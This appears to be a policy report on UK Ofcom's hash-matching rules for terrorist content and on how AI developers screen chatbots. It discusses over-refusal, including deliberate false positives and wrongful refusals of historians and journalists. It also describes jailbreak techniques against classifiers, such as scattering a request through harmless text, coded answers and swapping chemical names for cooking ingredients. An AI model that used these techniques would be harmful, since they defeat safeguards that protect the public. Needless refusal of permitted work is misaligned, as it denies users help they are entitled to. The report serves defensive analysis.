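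The government put the rules for hash matching and classifiers in different documents. DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) lists amendments to four existing codes and one new code on proactive technologies for "unknown content". Keeping the rules separate should make it easier to change those on classifiers without reopening those on hash matching.

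When Ofcom announced its proposals to require more technology in 2025, it argued generally that huge volumes of material appear every day and that services should stop illegal items before they reach users. In a statement to Parliament, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, the minister (Murray, 2026) makes a similar case for hash matching but does not explain why detection of new material is limited to child abuse.

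The most likely explanation is that new terrorist material is harder to judge because its meaning depends more on context. According to Ofcom, one organisation argued in a consultation on accrediting detection tools that terrorist content is especially difficult to identify because there are no standard definitions and too few hash databases, and that it needs careful review in context to prevent excessive removal. This supports Ofcom's caution about classifiers, but the shortage of databases is also a problem for the hash matching that Ofcom does recommend.

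#### Which services, and how strong a duty

The codes apply measures according to a service's size, type and level of risk. A note by Open Rights Group (2025) on the original proposals describes one scope as large services at medium or high risk, plus file-storage or file-sharing services of any size at high risk. Ofcom generally counts a service as large if it has more than 7 million monthly users in the UK. This scope appears to be the one used for the terrorism measure. If so, the measure could cover a two-person file host but would not cover a small discussion forum.

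Including small file hosts makes sense because extremists use them to store the copies they link to elsewhere. According to *Ofcom's proactive technology measures* (Smith, 2025), the measure as proposed in 2025 covered only visual material and relied on perceptual hashes. It would therefore catch a recompressed execution video but not the text of an attacker's manifesto.

The UK government explains in a memorandum on other Ofcom measures that the steps Ofcom recommends in a code are not mandatory in themselves. A service that follows all the relevant measures counts as having complied with the law. A service can use another method, but it has to show that the method works equally well, and it risks a fine. Most companies without specialist lawyers will probably follow the code.

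Britain also has a compulsory power that is separate from the codes. Ofcom can issue a *Technology Notice* requiring a particular service to deal with terrorist or child abuse content when this is necessary and proportionate (Ofcom, 2026).

| UK measure | What it means for terrorist content | Can a service choose another method? |
|---|---|---|
| Codes, November 2026 | Match uploads against hashes of known material | Yes, if it works equally well |
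| Crisis measures, June 2026 | Prepare a plan for a surge of illegal content | Yes, if it works equally well |
| Technology Notice | Use accredited technology on public content | No, once Ofcom has issued the notice |

The June measures resemble GIFCT's Incident Response Framework, but they come from a regulator. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) on crisis response recommends that some services also keep a dedicated channel for the police to contact them. A member of GIFCT could therefore receive alerts about the same attack from both GIFCT and the police. Their aims may conflict, since the police may need a copy of the footage that GIFCT's members are trying to remove.

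#### Precision and human review

Ofcom's existing approach to child abuse images indicates how it regulates errors. Under its first codes, in force since March 2025, certain services should match uploads against hashes of known abuse images. They should also strike an appropriate balance between precision and recall and have people review an appropriate share of the matches, but the code sets no minimum for precision or for the share reviewed.

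Applying the same approach to terrorist content would leave the most important choice to each company. Suppose a file host gets 1,000 matches a month and has one part-time moderator. Reviewing 50 of them (5%) might be enough for child abuse images, where a correct match almost settles whether to remove the file. For terrorist videos, the 950 unreviewed matches could include many true copies that belong to journalists or archives. A sensible rule would require more review of matches with labels such as "glorification" than of matches to footage of a recent attack.

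Technology Notices need a stricter standard because a service cannot refuse the tool. Ofcom may accredit a tool only if it meets government-approved minimum standards of accuracy, and it gave the government its advice on those standards on 8 May 2026. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom backed accreditation through an audit and rejected mandatory independent testing. Broadly, an audit examines a developer's evidence about how it built and tested its tool, whereas independent testers would run the tool on their own examples.

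Independent tests would be harder to manipulate, but a single pass mark could mislead because precision depends on how common terrorist videos are. A tool with 99% precision on a test in which half the videos are terrorist would have a precision of about 1% on a site where 100 in a million uploads are. Auditors can at least check whether the developer tested the tool under realistic conditions, but they depend on evidence from a company that wants to sell the tool. The best system would therefore probably use both tests and audits.

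A notice does not guarantee human review either, because Ofcom says a service may comply by using the technology alone or together with human moderators. A notice that requires accredited technology for terrorist content can cover only what users communicate publicly, while one for child abuse can also cover private messages. This limit protects private conversations, but it also means a notice could not make a service check a propaganda video in a private chat.

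#### Objections and what happens next

Smith, a lawyer who writes about internet law, objected broadly to the 2025 proposals. Under one of them, larger platforms would look for suitable technology against fraud and some other offences, using criteria that Ofcom called principles-based. Smith pointed out that these criteria described a process for evaluating and configuring the technology but set no concrete limits on how it should operate. Human rights law requires restrictions on speech to be clear enough for people to foresee their effect. His criticism is strongest for classifiers, whose scores are hard to predict, but a phrase such as "appropriate balance" is vague for hash matching too.

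He also contrasts Britain with the EU, whose Digital Services Act bars governments from imposing general monitoring on platforms. Checking every upload against a list is hard to distinguish from general monitoring, even if the software flags very few of them. Shenkman and colleagues opposed any legal requirement to filter, and the British measure comes close to one.

Small services may face the greatest difficulty. Baker (2026), writing on Open Rights Group's social media server, expects the measure to cover all file-sharing platforms. That is probably an exaggeration if the measure remains limited to high-risk services. Baker also expects many small services to choose between complying, blocking British users, and ignoring fines until Ofcom asks a court to block the service. Free software can do the matching, but a small service still needs a reliable list of hashes and people to review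 the matches.

GIFCT has the best-known database, but a service has to join, pay dues and sign an agreement to use it. Tech Against Terrorism has a smaller one. A British recommendation could therefore turn a private organisation's voluntary database into one of the few practical ways to comply with a public law. It would also give GIFCT's criteria more influence than they were meant to have. A match means a company thought an item met those criteria, which does not establish that a particular upload is illegal in Britain.

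The quality of the list also matters for other material. In May 2026, Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) recommended hash matching for intimate images shared without consent. Open Rights Group had objected that images in the database were not verified, so someone could get a harmless picture removed by submitting it. Company reviewers judge items before they enter terrorist databases, which partly protects against this, but a regulator that expects services to use a list has good reason to ask for independent checks of its entries.

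*Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) describes supporters of the Act who find Ofcom slow and cautious, and critics who object to excessive removal and the effect on small, low-risk forums. Limiting the terrorism measure to known material is unlikely to satisfy either side, because the measure will miss a new video on the day of its release and will still affect journalists who post copies of old ones.

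The codes were still before Parliament in early December 2026. The government submitted them on 16 November for a 40-day scrutiny period, and Ofcom may issue them if neither House objects. They would take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues them, so services would not have to act on them before mid-January 2027.

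## Screening what AI models produce

Ofcom's new measure covers copies of known terrorist material on services where people share files. A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude mostly writes new text for one person, so its developer usually has no earlier copy to compare an answer with. The developer still has to stop the chatbot from producing propaganda or helping to plan an attack.

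### What extremists use AI models for

GIFCT (2025) published the findings of a working group on AI that included companies, governments and outside experts. The group built on *Artificial Intelligence*, a report that Saltman and Gilmour (2025) wrote for GIFCT earlier that year. It scored nine threats by likelihood and impact, covering attack planning, radicalisation and recruitment. The scores are based on expert judgement and known cases, so they don't measure how often each kind of misuse happens.

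The group's priorities included extremists' use of AI to look up weapons or tactics. It judged that extremists were less likely to use AI to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, but that the impact would be greater if they did. It considered recruitment less common than the other two uses.

The group lists attacks in New Orleans, Las Vegas, Palm Springs and Pirkkala, Finland, as cases where the attackers reportedly used AI for planning or ideas. The evidence for New Orleans looks weaker than for the others, because the group's source is a BBC article about the attacker's smart glasses.

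The group also worried about chatbots that play an extremist. A lonely user may become attached to such a character, and a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may reinforce the user's views over months. A developer could check every message between them and find none that breaks a rule.

### The argument about recurrence

The case against using hash matching on AI models has three premises and a conclusion:

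1. Hash matching finds only copies and near copies of items on a list.
2. A model writes a new answer to each request, so a forbidden answer is almost never a copy of a listed item.
3. The answers are what the developer needs to screen.
4. Hash matching will therefore miss almost everything that matters.

Hash matching can only find copies, so it would not link two separately written speeches that make the same case for joining ISIS.

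Language models also rarely produce the same text twice. A model builds an answer from *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and usually picks each one partly at random from several likely candidates. If it chose between two equally likely words at 100 points in a speech, there would be about 10³⁰ possible versions.

Models sometimes reproduce existing text. A model may have memorised a manifesto that appeared many times in its training data, or it may copy one from a web page it has just opened. Hash matching could catch this in principle, but GIFCT's database holds only about 200 distinct texts, and each hash describes a whole document. One page of a 70-page manifesto would get a very different hash from the full text. A developer could instead check the model's output for ten-word sequences that also appear in the manifesto, but it would need a copy of the manifesto.

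Image generators can also produce near copies of their training images. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered about a hundred from Stable Diffusion after trying 350,000 of the images that appeared most often in its training data. That is a low rate even for heavily repeated images, so matching would still miss nearly everything such a generator makes.

The weakest premise is that only the answers need screening. Developers also handle material that recurs far more often:

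- **Uploaded images.** A user may upload a known ISIS poster and ask the model to translate its slogan or redraw it. Matching works here just as it does on Facebook. It also has the same difficulty with context, since the user may be a researcher.
- **Training data.** In December 2023, researchers at Stanford University reported more than 1,000 confirmed child abuse images in LAION-5B, a public collection of links to nearly six billion images that developers had used to train image generators. A developer can check such a collection against hash lists before training, which also makes it less likely that the model will reproduce the images.
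- **Copied prompts.** People share *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Some are well known enough to have names, such as "Do Anything Now", which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) mention in *Constitutional Classifiers*. A developer can match the fixed part of a popular jailbreak, but users can reword it in seconds.

The argument therefore holds for newly written answers, which are most of what a chatbot produces, but it is no reason to stop matching uploads and training data.

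### How AI companies screen now

In its account of preparing the model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it trains the model to refuse harmful requests, runs separate classifiers alongside it, and looks for misuse after conversations end. The training can make a large difference. On OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

*Input classifiers* screen the user's messages, and *output classifiers* screen the model's responses. They add protection because a jailbreak that gets past the model's own safeguards may still leave signs that a separate classifier can detect. A small developer that cannot train its own classifier can use an open-weight one, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard.

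According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 flag a query on certain topics, a less capable model answers it instead. When Fable 5 was released in June 2026, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic acknowledged that some of the flagged requests were harmless.

Those false positives were partly deliberate. In its description of the safeguards, Anthropic says it sets a "safety margin" around harmful requests, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. It made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that by August the company had reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85% to cut false positives, while still blocking work such as virology that could also help someone make a weapon.

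Developers also consider an account's behaviour over time. OpenAI's Astra refuses a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, also describes a safeguard called *safety context*, which combines warning signs from several conversations. This could help identify a user who asks about a synagogue's opening hours one day and about homemade weapons a week later.

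OpenAI and Anthropic state in their public child safety policies that they compare uploaded images with hashes of known child abuse material and report what they find to NCMEC. Anthropic also belongs to GIFCT but had not connected to its hash database of terrorist material by the end of 2025.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the design of one set of classifiers in detail. The original version, which Sharma and colleagues describe, was meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developers train it in four steps:

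1. They write a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining school chemistry.
2. A language model without the usual safety training writes thousands of requests and answers of each kind.
3. Software translates and rewords these examples and adds known jailbreak techniques to them.
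4. The developers train an input classifier and an output classifier on the results, together with ordinary harmless conversations.

The output classifier rescores the answer after each token and can stop it partway through. This lets users see an answer as the model writes it, without waiting for a check at the end.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version, with rewards of up to $15,000 for finding a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that would get detailed answers to nearly all of a set of ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One attempt appeared to succeed at first, but only because a software fault let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

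The early version also refused far too many harmless requests. Anthropic then trained a more practical version and tested it with automated attacks. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 86% without the classifiers to under 5% with them. The classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of real user traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Only the early version went through the 3,000-hour test with human attackers, so that test doesn't show how well the version with the low refusal rate resists them.

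#### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, describes the successor. Further testing of the old design had shown that attackers could scatter a harmful request through a longer harmless text, or get the model to answer in a kind of code that looked harmless on its own.

Such attacks often make the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. But the difference between those scores suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

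The main remedy is an *exchange classifier*, which evaluates the answer together with the request. A recipe with odd ingredients may look harmless on its own but harmful when read with a request that gives each ingredient a second meaning.

An exchange classifier takes more compute to run, so the researchers added a first check that takes little. While a model writes, it computes long lists of internal numbers called *activations*. A *linear probe* uses learned weights to turn these into a score, as the invented four-feature classifier for posters does, but with far more features. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. For one open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

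Training averages the probe's score over 16 tokens, so a single alarming word is less likely to trigger it. In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores.

| System | Computing cost (old version = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
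| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious vulnerability here is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model gives.

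The clearest improvement is the reduction in compute. The final system uses about one-fortieth as much as the exchange classifier and less than one twenty-fifth as much as the old version. If the old version still added about 24% to the compute needed to run a model, the new one would add less than 1%.

The evidence on security is weaker. At the old version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have revealed between three and four serious vulnerabilities on average, but would have revealed one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Nobody in Anthropic's reward programme found one for the two-classifier system either, but experts outside the programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

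Most of the fall in refusals probably came from different settings or traffic, not from the new design. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the old design refused only 0.073% of traffic in their own comparison. All these rates also include correct refusals.

These results may not carry over to extremism. Blocking universal jailbreaks removes much of the danger of chemical weapons because building one requires correct answers to many questions, but someone who wants a recruitment speech needs only one good answer. The line between harmful and legitimate requests is also less clear for extremism, because a novelist and a recruiter might ask for the same speech.

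### Results on violence and extremism

Developers test models on harmful requests before release and summarise the results in *system cards*. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult conversations based on real ones, chosen because its existing models handled them badly. Astra did as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol in every safety category. The scores do not measure how often users get harmful answers, because ordinary conversations are much easier and the tests left out the classifiers that protect the deployed model.

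The conversations about violence are closest to what GIFCT's working group described. The user's intent is usually clear only from the whole conversation. The model has to recognise the danger and try to calm the situation. OpenAI reports large gains on these tests, which it also ran with safety context switched on. Astra also responded more safely to requests for help planning violent attacks when it could use tools and take actions.

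OpenAI tested jailbreaks for violence as well as for biology and cyberattacks. Half the attacks came from a program whose attacks OpenAI had not used in training, so Astra was less likely to have just learned to recognise them. In a harder test, the attacker could adapt over several messages and try again, and one harmful answer counted as a failure. A model that resisted 99% of independent attempts would resist all 100 out of 100 only 37% of the time.

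Anthropic's results have both improved and worsened across recent models. Its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model usually answered single harmful requests harmlessly and had one of the lowest rates of needless refusal among recent models. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The model did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations and rarely refused harmless requests. These results cover every area of Anthropic's usage policy, so performance on violent extremism alone could have changed differently.

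Both cards also report that safety instructions on the claude.ai website improved how the models handled harmful requests. The Opus 5 card compares the website with Anthropic's developer interface, where the model ran without such instructions. The same model may therefore handle such requests less safely in another company's app.

Comparing the two companies would reveal little, because each writes its own test questions and decides which answers count as safe. GIFCT's working group found that the quality of *red-teaming*, in which people try to make a model misbehave, varies drastically. Testing for extremism also requires sensitive collections of real extremist material, which small developers may struggle to get.

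### Comparing meaning

Some methods fall between matching and classification. One compares *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a trained model produces to represent what a text or picture means. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists even if they share few words.

A common way to compare two embeddings is *cosine similarity*. The software multiplies the numbers in matching positions, adds up the results, and divides by the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A result of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an invented example:

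| Text | Embedding | Similarity to the listed passage |
|---|---|---:|
| Listed passage from a manifesto | (3, 4, 0) | 1.00 |
| The same passage in new words | (4, 3, 0) | 0.96 |
| A historian's critical summary | (4, 4, 2) | 0.93 |
| New propaganda on another theme | (4, 0, 3) | 0.48 |
| A bread recipe | (0, 0, 5) | 0.00 |

For the reworded passage, the calculation is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3 + 0 × 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A threshold of 0.95 flags this passage but not the historian's summary. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 flags the historian's summary too and still misses the new propaganda.

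Comparing embeddings with those of listed items resembles matching because it needs a list, and a reviewer can see which entry caused a flag. It resembles classification because a trained model determines what counts as similar, and its results may depend more on a text's subject than on the author's attitude. The Stanford researchers searched LAION-5B for known hashes, then used embeddings to look for more abuse images near the ones they had found.

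A chatbot developer could use embeddings to catch many rewordings of one manifesto or popular jailbreak. Embeddings could also link a poster to versions redrawn by an image generator, which a perceptual hash would treat as unrelated. The developer would still need to choose a similarity threshold that does not flag everyone who discusses the subject.

Another approach is to retrain a classifier quickly from a few examples. In December 2021, Meta described Few-Shot Learner, a system that it said could begin acting on a new kind of harmful content within weeks instead of months. The system starts from a model already trained extensively on language and images, so it needs only a few examples, and sometimes none, to learn a new category.

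Anthropic's constitution offers a similar shortcut. If a new extremist group adopts an ordinary phrase as its slogan, staff can add praise for the group to the forbidden list, and news and history about it to the permitted list. A language model then writes thousands of examples for retraining. Sharma and colleagues adapted their system to chemical weapons this way, by writing a new constitution. However, the invented examples may not resemble what supporters write, especially if the language model has no information about the group.

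| Method | What staff provide | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic hash | One file | Exact copies |
| Perceptual hash | One image or video | Copies that look alike |
| Embedding similarity | One text or image | Items with a similar meaning |
| Quickly retrained classifier | A few examples or a new rule | New items of the same kind |
| Conventional classifier | Thousands of labelled examples | New items of the same kind |

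Quick retraining is much closer to classification. It keeps no list of known items, so a reviewer cannot trace a flag to one entry. With so few examples, the classifier is also more likely to learn a misleading proxy, such as the language of the examples.

### A billion messages a day

The base rate matters even more for a chatbot than it did for the Home Office's video tool. Suppose users send a billion messages a day, one in a million (1,000 a day) seeks forbidden help with extremism, and the classifier catches 95% of those. The table compares three false-alarm rates. The higher two are Anthropic's refusal rates from 2025 and 2026, which come from weapons classifiers and are used here for illustration.

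| Harmless messages flagged | Forbidden messages caught | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.38% | 950 | 3.8 million | 0.03% |
| 0.05% | 950 | 500,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.001% | 950 | 10,000 | 9% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, only about one flag in 527 is correct. If a reviewer spent a minute on each flag, the developer would need more than 1,000 people working eight hours a day, and would have to let them read half a million harmless private messages daily.

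Refusing automatically is much easier to justify. If each user sends ten messages a day, a typical user would get one wrongful refusal about every 200 days.

Over 30 days, each innocent user sends 300 messages and gets an average of 0.15 false flags. Automatically banning accounts after one flag would therefore remove about 14 million innocent users. Banning them after three flags would remove about 50,000 if the errors were independent, and would still almost certainly catch someone who made five forbidden requests.

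But a classifier's errors on the same account are not independent. A historian of ISIS asks similar questions every day, and a classifier that misjudges one will probably misjudge others. It is therefore better to have a person review an account with repeated flags than to close it automatically.

### How a chatbot differs from a platform

Most conversations with a chatbot are private, so no other user can report a harmful answer. Developers have to monitor conversations themselves to find misuse, and GIFCT's working group notes that protecting users' privacy can limit this monitoring. The benefit of monitoring also varies, because a chatbot's answer reaches one person, who may post it, act on it or do nothing, whereas a violent post on Facebook can reach thousands of people at once.

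AI developers screen answers written by models they built themselves. YouTube can only decide what to do with a video somebody else recorded, but OpenAI can retrain its model to stop writing forbidden text. Developers therefore have more ways to prevent harm, and it is harder for them to claim that they merely host other people's speech.

A wrongful refusal usually does less harm than a wrongful deletion. If YouTube deletes the only copy of a video from Syria, investigators may lose evidence forever. If Claude refuses to summarise an ISIS speech, the speech still exists, and the user can explain the purpose or ask another model. A developer can therefore reasonably accept more false positives than a platform that deletes posts. Wrongful refusals are still unfair if they repeatedly affect the same people, such as Arabic speakers, journalists and content moderators. The working group lists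 gaps in languages and regions, excessive moderation and the misclassification of free speech among the weaknesses of current safeguards.

Users can generally appeal an account ban, but often not a single refusal, and they may not know whether the model or a classifier caused the refusal. Without appeals, developers also have less information about mistaken refusals. Successful appeals eventually drew attention to the Colombian police cartoon in Meta's bank, but a person who gets a needless refusal may simply leave. Developers could recover some of this information by having specialists review a sample of refusals from users who have agreed to it.

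Outsiders can test a chatbot more easily than a platform's classifier, because they can ask the chatbot questions about extremism and count the refusals without posting anything publicly. They would need to repeat each question, because the answers vary.

None of these safeguards covers a model that someone runs on their own computer. The working group warns that some models, including open-source ones, lack adequate protection, and that extremists could build AI systems of their own. If ChatGPT refuses a request, a determined user can switch to one of these systems, where no company checks the prompts or answers.

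## Sharing safety tools and signals among AI companies

If one chatbot refuses a request, the user can try another, and someone OpenAI bans for planning violence can open a Google account the same day. AI companies therefore have much the same reason to cooperate as the four platforms that agreed to share hashes in 2016. Six large developers exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. ROOST, a non-profit, gives moderation software to anyone who wants it. Lantern, a programme against child abuse, passes *signals* between companies, meaning any information that helps another company find abuse, such as a hash, a web address or a description of a tactic.

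### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about risks specific to the most capable models. Their experts and lawyers had spent about a year deciding what it should cover, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement has three categories:

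- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks or training data that somebody has deliberately corrupted
- threats, meaning attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, including information about who may be responsible
- dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human control.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 the members had exchanged all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks. The Forum had also used the exchange to prepare guidance and test data on *dual-use* prompts, which could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker.

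Suppose Anthropic discovers that people are getting weapons advice by replacing chemical names with cooking ingredients. It can send the prompts to Google, which can try them on its own model. If they work, Google can add similar examples to the training data for its classifiers. Neither company has to hand over a model or a classifier.

The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine permitted uses of shared information, all limited to safety and security. They include testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. Google could therefore train a classifier on prompts shared by Anthropic, but could not use them to advertise its own model as safer.

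The brief also separates voluntary sharing from *incident reporting*, in which a company formally notifies a government after a serious event. The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting. It argues that companies will share less if warning another developer can trigger a legal duty to report. This concern is realistic, but if warnings don't trigger that duty, six companies could know about a serious weakness for months before any government does. A law could avoid most of this conflict by basing the duty to report on how serious the event is, whether or not the company has told anyone else.

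The exchange focuses on threats to national security and public safety, so it may not cover much extremist material. A jailbreak that gets a model to help with nerve agents clearly belongs in it, but one that makes a chatbot write recruitment speeches is very different from the dangers the Forum emphasises. The recruitment jailbreak does not fit GIFCT's hash database either, because it is not an image, video or document by an extremist group. Neither body seems to have clear responsibility for this kind of misuse.

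Outsiders know little about how well the exchange works. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, said the details of how it was implemented and used were unclear. The Forum has since explained the categories and permitted uses. It says the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, which runs to July 2026, lists no statistical report on the exchange. GIFCT at least publishes how many hashes it holds and what labels they carry.

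#### Copying models and grading jailbreaks

In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were also using the Forum to detect *adversarial distillation*. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on an existing model's answers to a very large number of questions. This can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. The American companies forbid it in their terms of service and were worried about Chinese competitors.

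There is a safety argument for this cooperation, since a copy may acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards. But cheap copies also take business from the companies. This gives them a much stronger commercial interest in cooperating than they have in sharing a warning about nerve agents, so outsiders have more reason to ask what the companies exchange and how they use it.

The companies have also lacked a common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale it had been developing with partners, partly so that developers and governments could discuss jailbreaks in consistent terms. In November the Forum proposed its own scale. This scale grades a jailbreak by the capabilities it unlocks, its scope and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). It is modeled on CVSS, a scoring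 system that security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

These grades could help companies sort jailbreaks, as GIFCT's labels help them sort hashes. A jailbreak that lets anyone get rude jokes by pasting in one sentence would score high for ease and low for capability. One that gives an expert detailed help with a dangerous virus after two days of work would get the opposite scores, and most companies would want to deal with it first.

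### ROOST's free tools

Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox set up ROOST, short for Robust Open Online Safety Tools, which launched in February 2025 with $28 million in initial funding. The Christchurch Call became a partner because it wanted open-source tools against terrorist content. ROOST has no members-only database. It publishes programs and models that a company can run on its own computers:

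- Osprey, which came from Discord, looks for suspicious behaviour, such as 200 new accounts posting one link within a minute. Bluesky and other services use it to process more than 50 million events a day, according to ROOST.
- Coop, based on technology that ROOST bought from a company called Cove, sends flagged items to human reviewers and records their decisions. It can also file reports with NCMEC.
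- A collection of safety models includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and others from Mistral, Roblox, Musubi and Zentropi.

Some companies also share written policies. OpenAI released a set of teen safety policies through ROOST for use with gpt-oss-safeguard, and developers can translate or extend them. OpenAI noted that the policies did not reflect all its internal rules and safeguards, so a small company that copies them does not get the same protection that ChatGPT has.

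ROOST is far more open than the Forum, since anyone can inspect its code and test its models. But open code does not show how accurately a tool works in practice. In the announcement of ROOST's *Coop 1.0*, one company estimates that Coop cut its yearly spending on safety tools by about 95%, a figure that does not measure how much abuse the company found. In November 2026, ROOST launched independent research into the accuracy of tools that detect child abuse images. A similar study of terrorist material would help small companies choose among the models in the collection.

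Free software also leaves a company with most of the staff costs. A chatbot developer with five employees can install Coop to organise its reviews, but it still needs someone who can tell an ISIS slogan from an ordinary prayer.

### Lantern

The Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against child sexual abuse, started Lantern in 2023. Companies use it to share information about content, such as hashes, links and codewords, and about behaviour, such as an account that repeatedly contacts children. A company that receives this information investigates and applies its own rules. According to the Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing*, Lantern does not enforce rules automatically.

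Information about accounts can include a name, date of birth or contact details, as BSR noted in its assessment of the programme. Companies must therefore pass a compliance review and sign a legal agreement before they join, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* (2025). Thirty-five companies, including OpenAI, now take part. Banks and payment services can receive signals but cannot send them. Governments, police forces, charities and researchers cannot join.

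Lantern publishes figures on what companies did with the signals, but GIFCT does not publish such figures for its hash matches. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report* gives the figures for 2025, and subtracting them from the running totals gives the figures for the first two years.

| | 2023–2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Signals shared | just over 1 million | nearly 1 million |
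| Actions against accounts | 133,071 | 31,504 |
| Actions against links | 135,466 | 27,646 |
| Actions against content | 8,341 | 17,778 |
| All actions | 276,878 | 76,928 |

Companies took about 26 actions for every 100 Lantern signals in the first two years and about 8 in 2025. This drop does not show that the signals became less accurate, because a correct signal leads to no action if the abuser has no account with the recipient, and one link may lead to hundreds of removals. Estimating accuracy would require Lantern to publish how many signals companies investigated and how many of those proved groundless.

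### AI companies in GIFCT

At the end of 2025, GIFCT counted five members that offered AI services. It did not name them, and it counts many members under several kinds of service. Anthropic, which had joined that year, was not on the list of companies using or connecting to the hash database. Google, Meta and Microsoft were on it, but all three also run services where people publish or store files, so the list does not show whether they check images that users upload to their chatbots.

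GIFCT's membership list, updated in September 2026, included Anthropic and Amazon but not OpenAI, so five of the Forum's six companies were members. Three of those five were on GIFCT's database list at the end of 2025, and Anthropic may have connected to the database since then.

GIFCT membership can help Anthropic even without the database. If a GIFCT bulletin after an attack explains a new slogan, Anthropic can use the explanation to update its classifiers' training examples. For a chatbot that mostly writes new text, this may be more useful than a hash of the attacker's video.

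### What companies could share

Most existing arrangements combine several kinds of information that carry very different risks. The ratings in this table are rough judgements for extremist misuse of AI models.

| What companies share | Use against new material | Privacy risk | Danger if it leaks | Risk of false entries | Competition-law risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes | Very low | Low | Low | Medium: hard to check without the file | Low |
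| Example prompts | Medium: similar attacks | Medium: may quote users | High: others can copy them | Low: recipients can test them | Medium: may expose a rival's weaknesses |
| Descriptions of tactics | High | Low | Medium | Medium: may be too vague | Low |
| Account indicators | High for a returning user, otherwise low | High | High: identifies people | High: recipients may lack the context | High if companies agree on whom to exclude |
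| Written policies | High | Very low | Low | Low | Low unless companies agree to use one policy |
| Test sets | Medium: they reveal gaps but block nothing | Low if staff invent the examples | High for weapons, medium for propaganda | Medium: labels may be wrong | Low |
| Trained classifiers | High if the material resembles the training examples | Low | Medium: attackers can practise on them | High: wrong labels are hard to trace | Medium if one supplier dominates |

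Descriptions of tactics seem to be the best thing for AI companies to share first about extremism. A company could report that supporters of a group ask for a eulogy for a fictional fighter and then replace the name with a real one. This description covers thousands of possible prompts and identifies no user. The recipient can use a language model to write examples, then train a classifier on them. A vague warning about "coded language" would be much less useful and could lead to many needless refusals.

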